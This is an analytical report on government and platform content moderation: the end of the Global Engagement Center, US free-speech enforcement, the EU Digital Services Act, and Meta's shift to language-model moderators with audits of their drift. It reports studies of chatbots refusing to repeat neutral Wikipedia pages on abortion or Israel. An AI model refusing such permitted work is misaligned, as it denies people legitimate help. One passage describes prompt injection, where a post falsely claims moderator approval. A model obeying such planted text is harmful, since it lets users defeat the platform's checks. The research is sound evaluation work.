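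All this shows which staff and programmes the government lost, but not how much foreign disinformation spread as a result. Nobody had a good measure of GEC's benefits even before those losses. The 2022 inspectors found that GEC had not done the yearly evaluations it was required to do, and that most of the evaluations it did do were about counter-terrorism. But they praised some of its work, including a 2020 report on Russia's propaganda network that helped foreign governments and journalists recognise the network's methods.

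Measurement has since become harder. In 2023, State and the US aid agency began developing a way to assess their projects to counter Chinese influence, which cover more than disinformation. The work was still at an early stage when a January 2025 order paused foreign aid, and in March 2026 officials told GAO that they did not know whether it would resume. The claim that nothing of value was lost therefore has no more data behind it than predictions of disaster.

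Abolishing GEC seems to have been a poor fit for the complaint against it. Critics objected to its effect on American speakers, but they identified no such effect from its report on Russian propaganda. Closing GEC ended its foreign work along with the work they objected to. The April 2026 consent decree showed that the State Department could accept restrictions on tools aimed at Americans and keep its foreign work. Congress could have written similar restrictions in 2024, while GEC still had the staff to do that work.

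The research cuts are the hardest to justify as a remedy for government censorship. A university study of how rumours spread does not remove any posts, and if a grant did pay for flagging posts, the foundation could have prohibited spending the money that way.

### When campaigns against censorship widen

The new administration's policy on this subject began with an executive order that President Trump signed on 20 January 2025. It barred federal officials from taking part in, or spending public money on, conduct that would unconstitutionally abridge Americans' speech. The order was aimed at the government itself, but within a year officials were invoking free speech against private companies, advertisers, researchers and foreign citizens.

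In February 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, asked the public for examples of platforms restricting users because of their opinions or affiliations. It later investigated whether groups that criticised platforms had helped organise advertising boycotts, and demanded documents from Media Matters, a liberal media watchdog. In June it approved a merger of two advertising companies on condition that they did not co-ordinate to withhold advertising because of a publisher's politics.

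The FTC's supporters have a reasonable case for part of this. A platform that promises to apply its rules evenly but secretly doesn't may be deceiving its users, and competing advertisers who agree on a boycott may be breaking competition law. The FTC has statutory authority over both subjects, whatever the executive order covers. The case is much weaker against a group that mainly publishes criticism. In August 2025 a federal judge temporarily blocked the FTC's demand to Media Matters, finding that it was probably retaliation for the group's reporting.

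Visa policy changed more sharply. In May 2025 Rubio announced restrictions on foreigners he considered responsible for censoring Americans, such as officials who demanded that American platforms change their rules worldwide. A cable that December told consular officers to check visa applicants' employment histories for work in areas including fact-checking, content moderation and online safety. Pamuk reported for Reuters that the policy covered all applicants but called for closer review of those seeking H-1B visas, which many technology workers use.

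The policy's targets had shifted from foreign officials with power over platforms to people who study false claims or help a company enforce its own rules. Techdirt's *Rubio Wanted To Ban ‘Censors’ From Entering The US* (2026) points out that the policy could exclude someone whose job was keeping images of child sexual abuse off a website.

A State Department spokesperson defended the policy, saying the United States did not want foreigners coming "to work as censors muzzling Americans". The department also said that letting foreigners lead such censorship would insult and injure the American people (BTPM, 2025). Supporters can point out that Brazilian judges have ordered American companies to block accounts, that European regulators can fine those companies, and that a country has wide power to decide whom it admits. These arguments are strongest when applied to an official who ordered the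 removal of an American's post, but they give no reason to treat a fact-checker who only published a correction the same way.

Researchers already in the United States limited what they said publicly. One member of the Coalition for Independent Technology Research cut back public advocacy and stopped travelling abroad for fear of being deported or refused re-entry. Emma Briant, a British academic at Notre Dame, said she had censored her own writing and speaking. The coalition sued in March 2026, and its head wrote in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the government released a memo defending the policy only during the lawsuit.

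On 14 July Judge James Boasberg suspended the policy while the case continues. He found that studying platforms, reporting on misinformation and petitioning officials were protected activities. In this preliminary decision, he ruled that the coalition was likely to show that the government had unlawfully targeted protected viewpoints and work, as Law360's *DC Judge Stays State Dept. 'Censorship' Policy* reports. The government disputed the scope of the suspension, and on 4 November the court confirmed that it covered a contested paragraph, according to the list of filings in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio*.

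The visa policy drifted by the same test applied to CISA. Rubio had authority to announce restrictions and did so openly in May, but the instructions extending them to fact-checkers went out in a cable that the public learned about from reporters. "Censorship" proved as easy to stretch as "misinformation", and the policy came to punish research about speech, which does not serve the purpose of protecting speech.

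The FTC's inquiry into platforms' promises fits its statute, but its demand to Media Matters was hard to connect with consumer protection. Supporters may feel that such measures correct an earlier wrong, and some of the earlier conduct was wrong. They would still object if the next administration used the same visa powers against foreigners who campaign for fewer rules on speech.

### The Oversight Board's opinion on Covid-19

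Meta pays for its Oversight Board through a trust. The board can order Meta to restore or remove a particular post, but its advice on general rules is not binding.

In January 2021, in its first decision on Covid-19, the board restored a post that Facebook had removed. In the post, a French user criticised the authorities for refusing to authorise hydroxychloroquine as a treatment. The board called Facebook's rule on imminent harm inappropriately vague and asked for a clear and accessible policy on health misinformation. Eleven days later Facebook announced its longer list of banned vaccine claims. Facebook may have been preparing the list already, but the sequence shows a difficulty with asking for clarity, because a company can make a vague rule clearer by listing more things that it forbids.

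In July 2022 Meta asked the board whether it should keep removing Covid-19 misinformation or switch to labelling and demoting it. By then Meta had removed 27 million items from Facebook and Instagram and restored 1.3 million of them, about 5%, after appeals. Its list of banned claims had grown to about 80.

The board answered in April 2023. It accepted that Meta could keep removing false claims likely to contribute directly to imminent physical harm while the World Health Organization's global emergency lasted. But it told Meta to reassess each of the 80 claims, consult people with different views, and prepare for the end of the emergency. It also asked Meta to publish information about government requests to remove Covid-19 content, which would have helped people judge claims about White House pressure.

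This was close to the test for drift, because it meant checking whether each item still served the rule's purpose. But it came late, almost two years after Facebook dropped its ban on claims that the virus was man-made. The board also had to wait for Meta to request a policy opinion.

When Meta withdrew its worldwide Covid-19 rules in June, after the global emergency had ended, it kept them in countries that still had their own emergency declarations. This followed the board's advice about planning for the end of the emergency, though Meta would have had to reconsider the rules anyway after the WHO's decision. Once the emergency ended, Meta also had much less reason to review the claims one by one. But several of the vaccine claims from 2021 remained in its general rules, and reviewing those individually would still have been useful.

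### Reasons, appeals and audits in the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act generally requires a platform that restricts a post to send the user a statement of reasons. The statement must identify the restriction, the facts behind it, the law or company rule involved, any use of automation, and how the user can object. All but small platforms also send these statements, without personal data, to a public database.

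The database could help outsiders detect drift. A jump in removals under one rule might mean that moderators had started reading the rule more broadly, or that more people were breaking it. The statements do not include the posts, and each company chooses how to classify its decisions, so a researcher would need samples of the posts to tell the difference.

| Check | Who starts it | What it can do | Main limit |
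|---|---|---|---|
| Internal appeal | The user, or someone whose report the platform rejected | Reverse the decision | The platform reviews itself, though not by automation alone |
| Outside dispute body | Either of the same people | Give an independent opinion, normally within 90 days | The platform doesn't have to follow it |
| Yearly audit of the largest platforms | The law | Find breaches and recommend changes | The platform chooses and pays the auditor |
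| Crisis mechanism | The Commission, on the advice of national regulators | Require the largest platforms to assess and reduce a threat | Three months, with one extension of up to three more |

Under the crisis mechanism, the Commission must publish its decision, and the power lapses after six months at most. Britain's emergency work in 2020 had neither protection. The companies choose which measures to take, and the Commission must report to the European Parliament and the member states. But the Act defines a crisis loosely, as extraordinary circumstances that seriously threaten public security or health in a large part of the EU. The Commission had not used the mechanism by the end of 2025, so nobody knew how strictly it would read that definition or whether companies would keep their emergency measures afterwards.

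By early 2026 the Commission had counted about 165 million challenges through platforms' own appeal systems, and platforms had reversed almost 50 million decisions, or 30%. In the first half of 2025, outside bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of those they closed. These figures cover every kind of rule, including those on scams and nudity, so they do not measure mistakes about misinformation.

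A 30% reversal rate on appeal can overstate the share of all removals that were wrong, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal. Suppose a platform removes a million posts and 50,000 of the removals are mistakes. If 20% of the wrongly treated users appeal, along with 2.5% of the others, the platform receives 33,750 appeals. If it grants the 10,000 justified appeals, the reversal rate is about 30%, although only 5% of the removals were wrong. The other 40,000 mistakes stay in place because nobody appealed them.

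Critics argue that the Act itself causes many of these mistakes. Once someone reports a post as illegal, the platform may become liable if it leaves the post up and the report turns out to be right. The largest platforms must also reduce "systemic risks", including harm to public debate and public health, or they may face heavy fines. A platform that wrongly removes a post usually faces only an appeal, and many users never file one. In 2025 the Republican majority on the House Judiciary Committee called the Act a foreign threat to American speech, arguing that companies would apply Europe's standards everywhere because a single set of rules is cheaper.

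The Commission replies that the Act makes no new kind of speech illegal, and that more than 99% of moderation decisions in the EU enforce companies' own terms. This reply answers the claim that regulators order most removals, but it is less convincing about indirect pressure. A company worried about a vague risk to public debate might tighten its terms, and every resulting removal would count as the company's own choice.

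The Act also gives platforms some reason to leave lawful posts up. Platforms must consider freedom of expression when they enforce their terms and reduce risks, and must temporarily stop processing reports from people who often send plainly unfounded ones. A company also breaks the Act if it denies users reasons for its decisions or a working appeal. Whether these rules balance the fear of missing something harmful depends on what regulators punish. Companies would have a much stronger reason to avoid removing lawful posts if the Commission fined one for doing so systematically.

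## Running moderation with language models

Platforms used to rely on people, or on software trained on people's earlier decisions, to judge whether a post broke their rules. By late 2026 Meta was using large language models (LLMs) for much of this work, so the scope of its moderation now depends partly on written instructions that staff can change in an afternoon.

### From a new post to an appeal

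Suppose a platform bans false information about how to vote, and a resident posts that the Elm Street polling station has closed because of a burst pipe. Platforms build their systems differently, but a typical one would work roughly like this.

The system first has to select the post. Running an LLM on every post is expensive. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, the study of Bluesky posts, researchers paid up to $49 to have Google's Gemini 3.5 judge 4,000 posts. At that price, 100 million posts would cost about $1.2 million. A cheaper program therefore scans new posts and sends the LLM those that look risky, along with posts that users have reported. The LLM will only check the Elm Street post if the program flags it or a user reports it.

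The software then assembles a prompt, the text the model works from. The prompt contains the rule, its exceptions and perhaps some sample decisions, an approach researchers call policy-as-prompt. The software adds the post and whatever context the designers have chosen, such as the surrounding conversation or a page from the election office's website. Without the conversation, the model can't determine whether the resident is spreading the story or quoting it to warn neighbours that it is a hoax.

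The model returns a verdict, often with a score and a short explanation that cites part of the rule. The explanation is useful to a reviewer or an angry user, but it is also generated text, so it can sound convincing without describing what produced the verdict.

Ordinary software compares the score with thresholds that staff have set. It might remove a post that scores above 0.95, send one that scores between 0.6 and 0.95 to a person, and leave the rest alone. Staff have to check the scores against real outcomes, because a score of 0.95 means little unless about 95 in 100 such posts break the rule. They can make the system much stricter by lowering a threshold, without changing the written policy.

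If the system removes the post, the resident should receive a reason and a chance to appeal. The appeal may go to a person or to another model, although the EU's Digital Services Act doesn't let platforms decide complaints by automation alone. The outcome can become training data for the next model.

### Rewriting a rule in minutes

A classifier, by contrast, is a model that has learned from labelled examples to sort posts into fixed categories, and it has no written rule to edit. Facebook's ban on saying that Covid-19 was man-made lasted 107 days. To enforce such a ban with a classifier, staff have to collect relevant posts, agree on which ones break the rule, and train and test the model, then retrain it when the ban ends. With an LLM, they can add a sentence to the written rules and later delete it.

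Being able to change rules quickly helps a platform respond to an emergency or correct a bad rule, but it also removes a practical obstacle to drift. An employee who changes "false claims about how to vote" to "misleading claims about voting" extends the rule from wrong polling dates to arguments about fraud, and the system can apply the new wording to every post the same afternoon. When a platform had to brief thousands of moderators or relabel a training set, many people saw the change and could ask who had approved it.

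*It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (Neumann, Turk and colleagues, 2026) argues that editing a prompt is harder than it looks. Staff still have to write the new wording carefully, evaluate it and try it out, which will take a responsible platform more than a few minutes. The model is also supposed to prioritize its developer's instructions over the platform's prompt. And a user can hide instructions to the model in a post (prompt injection), for example by saying that a moderator has already approved the post.

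Neumann and colleagues worry most about communities that govern themselves. In a forum where volunteers write and enforce the rules, arguing over hard cases teaches the volunteers what their members mean and when a rule has gone out of date. If an LLM takes over enforcement, they expect the volunteers to lose that expertise. The volunteers might also keep the prompt secret so that users can't get round it, or reword the rules to suit the model. The paper therefore recommends using LLMs only to assist people's decisions or supplement their discussions.

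The loss of expertise is a prediction, since the paper makes an argument and reports no experiment. A forum with two tired volunteers and ten thousand members might gain more from the help than it loses in expertise. The point about secrecy is stronger, because members can't object to a wider rule if they can't read it.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Even an accurate model can wrongly flag more posts than it correctly flags if few posts break the rules. Suppose a platform receives 100 million posts, of which 0.5% are violations, and its model catches 90% of the violations but wrongly flags 1% of the permitted posts. The model would correctly flag 450,000 posts and produce 995,000 false positives. Its precision, the share of flagged posts that did break the rules, would be about 31%.

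| | 0.5% of posts violate | 0.25% of posts violate |
|---|---|---|
| Violations | 500,000 | 250,000 |
| Violations caught | 450,000 | 225,000 |
| Permitted posts wrongly flagged | 995,000 | 997,500 |
| Precision | 31% | 18% |

In the first column, more than two-thirds of the flags are wrong. When violations halve, precision falls to 18%, even though the model is as good as before, because there are fewer violations to find and almost as many permitted posts to flag by mistake.

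People could check every flag, but at 30 seconds each, the 1.4 million flags in the first column would take about 12,000 hours. The platform could instead raise its threshold for flagging posts. If it then flagged only 0.1% of permitted posts and caught only 70% of violations, precision would rise to 78%, but missed violations would triple from 50,000 to 150,000.

The Bluesky study shows the same effect in real posts. The researchers assembled four sets of 1,000: random posts, posts that Bluesky had already labelled, unlabelled posts that closely resembled the labelled ones, and posts from verified organisations such as news outlets. Two researchers judged each post against Bluesky's rules, and a third settled disagreements. They found violations in 2.7% of the random posts and 83.7% of the labelled ones.

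With identical instructions, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had a precision of 31% on the random posts and 87% on the labelled ones. Gemini 3.5 had a precision of 55% on the random posts and 88% on the labelled ones. A company that tests its moderator mostly on posts it has already restricted could therefore report a much higher precision than users will experience. The figures for random posts are rough, since fewer than 30 of those posts broke the rules.

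### Written instructions compared with past decisions

The researchers mainly wanted to compare two ways of telling a model what to do. In the instruction-driven method, they gave it up to 3,000 words of policy that defined each label, explained the reasons behind the rules, and detailed their limits and exceptions. (Meta's policy is about 26,000 words long.) In the example-driven method, they gave it ten of Bluesky's past decisions for each label and ten safe posts. They chose the past decisions at random, for being typical of the label, or for resembling the post under review.

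They scored the results with F<sub>1</sub>, which combines precision with recall, the share of violations that the model finds:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

On random posts, Gemini 3.5 scored 0.60 with the written policy and 0.59 with typical examples, while Bluesky's own combination of software and human moderators scored 0.22. This large improvement came entirely from finding more violations. Bluesky's system found only 12% of them but wrongly flagged no posts in the random sample. Gemini 3.5 found 67%, but 45% of its flags were wrong. A platform that cares most about leaving lawful speech alone might reasonably prefer Bluesky's system despite its lower score.

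The models also found many violations that Bluesky had missed. The researchers judged that 35% of the unlabelled posts resembling labelled ones broke the rules, and Gemini 3.5 caught 87% of those with a precision of 80%. None of the four main models flagged any post from a verified organisation when working from the written policy, although official accounts are an easier test than arguments between ordinary people.

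Using examples was the more expensive method. It roughly tripled the cost of the commercial models and made Gemma 4, a Google model that anyone can download, take more than six times as long. With examples, Gemma 4 found 92% of violations, up from 67%, but the share of its flags that were correct fell from 42% to 31%.

Models did worst when the examples they were given closely resembled the post under review, because they then flagged too much, especially as rude. All three ways of choosing examples supplied the same number of violations, so the resemblance itself probably caused the problem. This is a warning for designers, who might expect the closest precedent to help most. Written rules are also easier to check against a mandate, because a reader can compare 3,000 words of policy with what the platform's leaders approved, while a hundred examples only imply a rule that nobody has written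 down.

But writing a rule down does not determine how a model will apply it. The researchers asked Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 to cite the rules behind their verdicts on posts Bluesky had labelled. Of the 177 rules, 40% were never cited by either model, though some of those may not have been relevant to the posts. When the two models disagreed, they usually cited different rules. For example, one classed a crude insult about Christ as intolerance, while the other classed it as rude.

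Two of the researchers then judged which model had made the better decision in each disagreement. Their agreement with each other was only 0.27, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Two platforms with the same policy and different models could therefore enforce noticeably different rules in borderline cases, and people might not agree on which platform was right.

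Training can also interfere with a new instruction. Meta built Llama Guard from a general model and trained it to screen conversations with chatbots using a fixed list of harms. Using that list, it scored 0.14 on the random posts, against 0.44 for the general model, and flagged 15% of the posts from verified organisations. With Bluesky's policy instead, it flagged 4% of those posts but still did worse than the general model. Deleting a rule from a prompt may therefore not remove everything the model learned from that rule in training.

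### What Meta has delegated

In May 2025 Meta reported that LLMs were beginning to outperform people "for select policy areas", according to WYSU (2025). In March 2026 it announced that it would introduce "more advanced AI systems" across its apps over the next few years and rely less on outside contractors (Meta, 2026). Bloomberg Government's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that these systems are built on LLMs. Meta said its rules would not change.

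In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta promised to compare each AI system with its most experienced reviewers, to put AI first only where it had beaten existing methods in all of Meta's tests, and to keep monitoring it afterwards. People would still write the policies, make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts, and decide when to inform the police. Meta did not promise that people would make the final decision on appeals over single posts, which are the usual remedy for someone whose political post has been removed.

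The change came faster than "the next few years" suggests. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) summarises a Financial Times report from June that LLMs had already replaced half of human review requests. Meta planned for them to handle nine in ten moderation tasks for some types of content by the end of the year. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* dates the first half of that shift to 2025, which would be before the public announcement. Informants said Meta wanted the billions of dollars in savings to help pay for its investment in AI. Meta denied this and said the aim was better moderation.

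According to heise online, Meta had been using Google's Gemini and told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. The models had been trained partly on people's decisions on appeals. Those decisions are a sensible source of careful judgements, but the supply will shrink if people decide fewer cases.

Meta also uses LLMs to find violations that are not visible in the post itself. MediaPost's *Meta* (2026) reported in October that a new model looks for advertisements that seem harmless but that Meta strongly suspects of leading people to illegal content. Few people would object to that when the content is child sexual abuse material. The same method would be much more dangerous under a misinformation rule, because the model would be acting on what a statement might lead to rather than on its content.

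Other large platforms also rely heavily on automation, though not necessarily on LLMs. Neumann and colleagues write that classifiers moderate content first on TikTok and X as well as Meta's apps, while people mostly review difficult cases and appeals or label training data. Bluesky uses an outside company's software to apply labels such as nudity and graphic media, and human moderators to label rudeness, intolerance and threats. Smaller services can also adopt policy-as-prompt cheaply, because OpenAI's downloadable model, gpt-oss-safeguard, applies whatever written policy a developer gives it.

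### Meta's test figures and its employees' complaints

Meta says its newer systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people when enforcing its rules and find 10% more violations. But in November, employees complained to The Guardian that the systems miss nuance, especially outside English, and take down posts that don't break any rules, as Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*. One employee said that getting a complicated case to someone who could help was "so much more difficult now", and another had tried to contact teams that no longer existed.

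The staff described "skeleton teams". Harrison Dupré writes that some are half or two-thirds of their former size, while *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) reports cuts of half or two-thirds. Meta cut about 8,000 jobs across the company that spring, a tenth of its workforce, according to The Straits Times' *Fear and anger brew inside Meta amid AI frenzy* (2026).

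Both sides could be right. Employees hear about the cases that went badly, and an LLM could do better than people on average while doing worse on satire or political argument. Meta's averages can't settle this, because the company gave them without the underlying error rates or a breakdown by rule and language. It also did not say whether the tests used random posts or posts already flagged, which can greatly affect precision.

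A system with a lower error rate can also make more mistakes in total if it reviews more posts. If people review a million posts and get 5% wrong, they make 50,000 mistakes. A system with a 13% lower error rate would get 4.35% wrong. If its low cost let Meta review ten million posts, it would make 435,000 mistakes.

The more detailed results in Meta's March announcement have little to do with political speech. One AI system caught twice as much sexual solicitation as the review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes, and another stopped 5,000 login-theft attempts a day that no team had caught before. These results are good reasons to use AI against scams and solicitation, but weak evidence of how well it would judge disputed claims about vaccines or elections.

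Meta regularly publishes a figure for precision. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts precision at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram in mid-2026, so roughly one in eleven or twelve posts that Meta acted against had broken no rule. Both figures are far above the 31% in the invented example. To reach 91%, the model in that example could wrongly flag only about one permitted post in 2,200.

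The company also describes its mistakes in a way that makes them sound much rarer. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says that the company wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of items posted in one quarter of 2025. Both figures can be accurate, because the first is a share of the posts Meta acted on and the second is a share of everything posted. Less than 0.1% could still mean nearly 100 million wrongful removals for every hundred billion items. Meta also disclosed that a software bug had briefly more than doubled its false positives late in 2025.

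Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that people label samples of the posts Meta acted on, and a third person settles any disagreement. The labellers apply Meta's own policies, so they measure whether enforcement matches the company's reading of its rules. If Meta widened that reading, they would count the additional removals as correct. The 91% also combines decisions by people and by software, so readers can't tell from it whether the LLMs improved or worsened enforcement.

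Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, welcomed the potential for Meta's plan to prevent wrongful removals and give users better explanations, if it worked as Meta hoped. The Oversight Board has since had confidential access to the system. In October, several months into the rollout, the board published *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), which asked for evidence on how LLMs compare with classifiers and human reviewers, when a case should go to a person, and how outsiders could audit the results.

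### When the model must judge whether a claim is true

A model can often apply a rule against nudity or scams from the post alone. For example, Meta's system identified a fake shop from its use of a real logo, unusually low prices and a suspicious web address. But to apply a rule against misinformation to the Elm Street post, a model would need to know whether a pipe burst, and like a human moderator, it can't tell that from the wording.

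The Bluesky study doesn't show how well models can check facts, because none of the labels it tested covers misinformation. The models also had no outside sources to check facts against. A platform therefore can't use such results as evidence for automated fact-checking.

To check a post, a model can draw on what it learned in training, but that won't include events from this morning. It can match the post to an existing fact-check, though the Election Integrity Partnership found none for most of its cases. It can also search the web, and a capable model may quickly settle a question about polling hours by finding the election office's page.

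Searching works less well when the authorities are uncertain or divided. In February 2021, a model instructed to follow the World Health Organization could have changed its verdict on a laboratory origin for Covid-19 within days, with the same prompt. The list of trusted sources is therefore part of the mandate, and changing a source can widen or narrow what the system removes as much as changing the rule can.

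LLMs also sometimes invent facts or sources, which the Oversight Board lists among the known risks. A reviewer can spot a mistake in a nudity case by looking at the picture, but an invented fact-check is harder to spot unless the reviewer opens the source.

X avoids some of this difficulty by letting LLMs draft Community Notes while human raters decide which notes appear. The original post stays up, so a wrong note does less damage than a wrong removal, but many misleading posts never get a note.

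### Political and language bias

Groups that monitor online censorship reported surges in restrictions on Facebook and Instagram accounts around political events in Brazil, the EU, Turkey and the United States. One of these groups, Repro Uncensored, recorded 210 account takedowns in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, about six times the 2025 monthly rate, according to *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences*. Meta called claims of enforcement based on political affiliation "baseless".

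The count is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't establish bias or show that AI caused the rise. More people may have reported takedowns to the group as it became better known, and some of the accounts may have broken the rules. Meta's denial doesn't rule out bias, because a company can apply one set of rules to everybody and still use a model that misreads one side's slang or jokes more often.

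Comparing removals is not enough to detect that. If 0.5% of one party's posts on the invented platform break the rules and 0.25% of the other's do, a model that treats both parties identically will be right in 31% of its flags against the first party and 18% of its flags against the second. Both parties' supporters can then make a truthful complaint, because the first party is flagged more often and the flags against the second are more often wrong. Yet a permitted post from either party has the same 1% chance of being flagged. A tester could look for bias in the model itself by swapping the parties' names in otherwise identical posts and checking whether the verdict changes.

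The Bluesky study did not test for bias, but it names three places where bias could enter: the model, the platform's policy and the past decisions used as examples. Meta's models could have picked up any bias in its human reviewers' past decisions.

Meta says its new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before. This could help people whose languages had few moderators or none. But supporting a language doesn't ensure accurate moderation in it, and Neumann and colleagues and Meta employees report weaker performance outside English. A global average can hide this difference. If 90% of Meta's actions were in languages where its precision was 93%, and the rest were in languages where it was 73%, its average precision would still be 91%.

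A model that understands a language poorly can also leave dangerous posts up. *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*, by the internet rights campaign group APC, warns that Meta's job cuts reached the teams that deal with incitement and co-ordinated disinformation, and recalls earlier failures in which online abuse turned into persecution offline. APC fears that Meta will remove too little, while the employees who spoke to The Guardian complained mainly about excessive removals. The same model can make both mistakes, missing a coded threat and deleting a post that quotes it to warn others.

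## Measuring drift in a language-model moderator

A language-model moderator can start removing different posts even if nobody changes the published rules. A supplier may replace the model, an engineer may lower a threshold, or users may start posting about something else. To tell these causes apart, a platform has to keep old posts and old versions of the moderator and compare them with the new ones.

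### Where the scope can move

Companies rarely publish who approves changes to their moderation systems, so the middle column of this table is an informed guess.

| What changes | Who probably approves it | Why people might miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Policy text in the prompt | Policy staff, and senior leaders for large changes | The prompt can change while the public rules stay the same |
| Examples | Senior moderators or engineers | No written rule changes |
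| Model version | Engineers, or only the supplier | The new model may keep the old one's name |
| Threshold for action | Engineers or operations staff | Only a number changes |
| Selection of posts | Whoever runs the cheaper program that filters posts | Reports on the model's accuracy leave the filter out |
| Feedback from past decisions | Often nobody, if retraining is automatic | The change is gradual |

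Changes to the policy text are the easiest to find, because anyone with both versions can compare them. Their effects are harder to predict. *Case as Judge* (2026) warns that even minor changes in wording can alter decisions on unchanged content. In the Bluesky study, *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, detailed rules roughly halved flagging, so an employee who trims such rules to save money could greatly widen enforcement without meaning to.

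Policy changes are harder to trace when a moderator relies on examples instead of written rules. *Case as Judge* describes a moderator that looks up past cases and counts the label of each sufficiently similar one as a vote. Staff change its policy by relabelling the stored cases, so there is no new wording to compare.

Platforms are probably most likely to miss a change in the model version, because they may not make it themselves. OpenAI's *Moderation* guide tells developers to use the results of its free moderation service to enforce their own policies. The model's name, "omni-moderation-latest", does not identify a fixed version. According to OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model*, this model added categories of harm and recalibrated the scores. A platform that removed everything scoring above 0.8 could have kept that threshold and still started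 removing different posts. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) compared the documentation of five commercial moderation services and found that only two gave a date for the model and only one identified its version.

Feedback works more slowly, because a model picks up its reviewers' wider standard only when it is retrained on their decisions.

### AI Watchman

Outsiders can't read a company's prompts, but they can give a model the same text every few weeks and record the results. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Watchman, a system built to do this.

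The researchers took 401 topics from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, and added 20 that earlier research had found to be heavily censored on the Chinese web. They collected about ten Wikipedia pages per topic, for a total of 3,121 different pages in 52 categories. They used a fixed version of each page so that later edits couldn't affect the results. They chose Wikipedia for its neutral tone, which makes a refusal more likely to reflect a page's subject than its style.

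Roughly every two weeks in the summer of 2025, the system asked chatbot models to repeat each page word for word. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4.1, its successor GPT-5, and the Chinese company DeepSeek's model, which received the pages in both English and Chinese. The system counted a response as a refusal if it contained an error code or a listed phrase such as "I can't repeat". If a GPT model rejected a page as too long, the system tried again with the first 19,000 characters. It also sent the pages each week to OpenAI's moderation service, which only flags text.

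GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of the pages on average and GPT-5 refused 1.2%, which fits OpenAI's announcement that GPT-5 would refuse less. Two other changes came without an announcement. Between 18 August and 1 September, GPT-4.1's refusal rate on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%. In the week of 2 September, when Texas was passing a law against mailing abortion pills, GPT-5's refusal rate on abortion rose from zero to 20%, and GPT-4.1's reached 30% soon afterwards.

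These percentages come from small counts. Each topic has about ten pages, so the rise on Israel amounts to roughly four pages, and GPT-5's rise on abortion came from two, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion". With 52 categories and several models, a few small categories will jump by chance. The 18 August run, the starting point for the Israel finding, was also incomplete, covering 2,650 of the usual 3,774 items (some pages count under more than one topic).

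The researchers checked the abortion result by giving GPT-4.1 some of the pages 100 times each. The model refused "History of abortion" every time and never refused "Skilled worker", an unrelated control page. It explicitly refused "Abortion" 88 times and avoided repeating it the other 12. It also refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although that page had passed in every earlier run, so a single attempt can give the wrong impression of a borderline page. The researchers concluded that refusals on abortion had probably risen, but they could not say why. Only timing links the Texas law to the apparent increase.

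Two of the project's members, Metaxa and Engler (2026), have since written more cautiously about it in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*. They say that refusals on Israel "may have substantially increased" and that GPT-5's abortion refusals returned to their earlier level a week later. A yearly audit would almost certainly have missed such a brief change. They now recommend repeating each prompt 15 to 25 times. Running the original system weekly, without repeats, would have cost about $11,000 to $14,000 a year.

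The study's strongest evidence of drift concerns the moderation service, though the researchers gave it much less attention. An older version of the service flagged 12 of the 3,774 items. The newer version flagged 90, and then 89 or 90 in every complete run that summer, so the increase probably came from the change of version rather than random variation. The newer version covers more categories of harm, but these explain little of the increase, because 81.5% of the flagged content was flagged for violence, which the older version also covered. One flagged page was a biography that mentioned the car crash that killed Joe Biden's first wife and daughter. The newer version may also be better at catching real threats, but encyclopaedia pages contain hardly any, so this test mostly shows its false positives.

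The chatbot results are weaker evidence about moderation of users' posts. A model that refuses to repeat a page about abortion might still leave up a post on the subject. GPT-4.1 cited length in 69.8% of its refusals, although it repeated hundreds of longer pages. The count also excluded responses that summarised or altered a page without disclosing it, so some of GPT-5's apparent improvement may be a change in how it refuses. Finally, AI Watchman used the interface for software developers. Lipphardt and colleagues (2026) found that companies' websites consistently moderate more strictly than these interfaces, so ordinary users may have met more refusals than AI Watchman recorded.

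### Newer audits

Since AI Watchman, researchers have mostly compared successive releases instead of monitoring models continuously. In these comparisons, newer models were not consistently stricter. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) covered eight releases and found that newer GPT and Claude models refused less by default, while a newer Qwen model refused more. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tested models that mark essays and found that all five updates changed how severely the models marked, but the direction varied, even between updates from the same company.

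An update can also change which items a model selects much more than it changes its average score. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, gave old and new versions of three models the same research proposals and instructions. The newer Qwen model scored slightly more generously, yet 37% of the top-scoring group changed. The newer Mistral model gave 93% of proposals the same score but still wrote a different justification for each. If this happened to a moderation model, its explanations would look normal, but the removal threshold would no longer distinguish between most posts.

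Keeping the same named version of a model does little to protect against drift. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same name, two months apart, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

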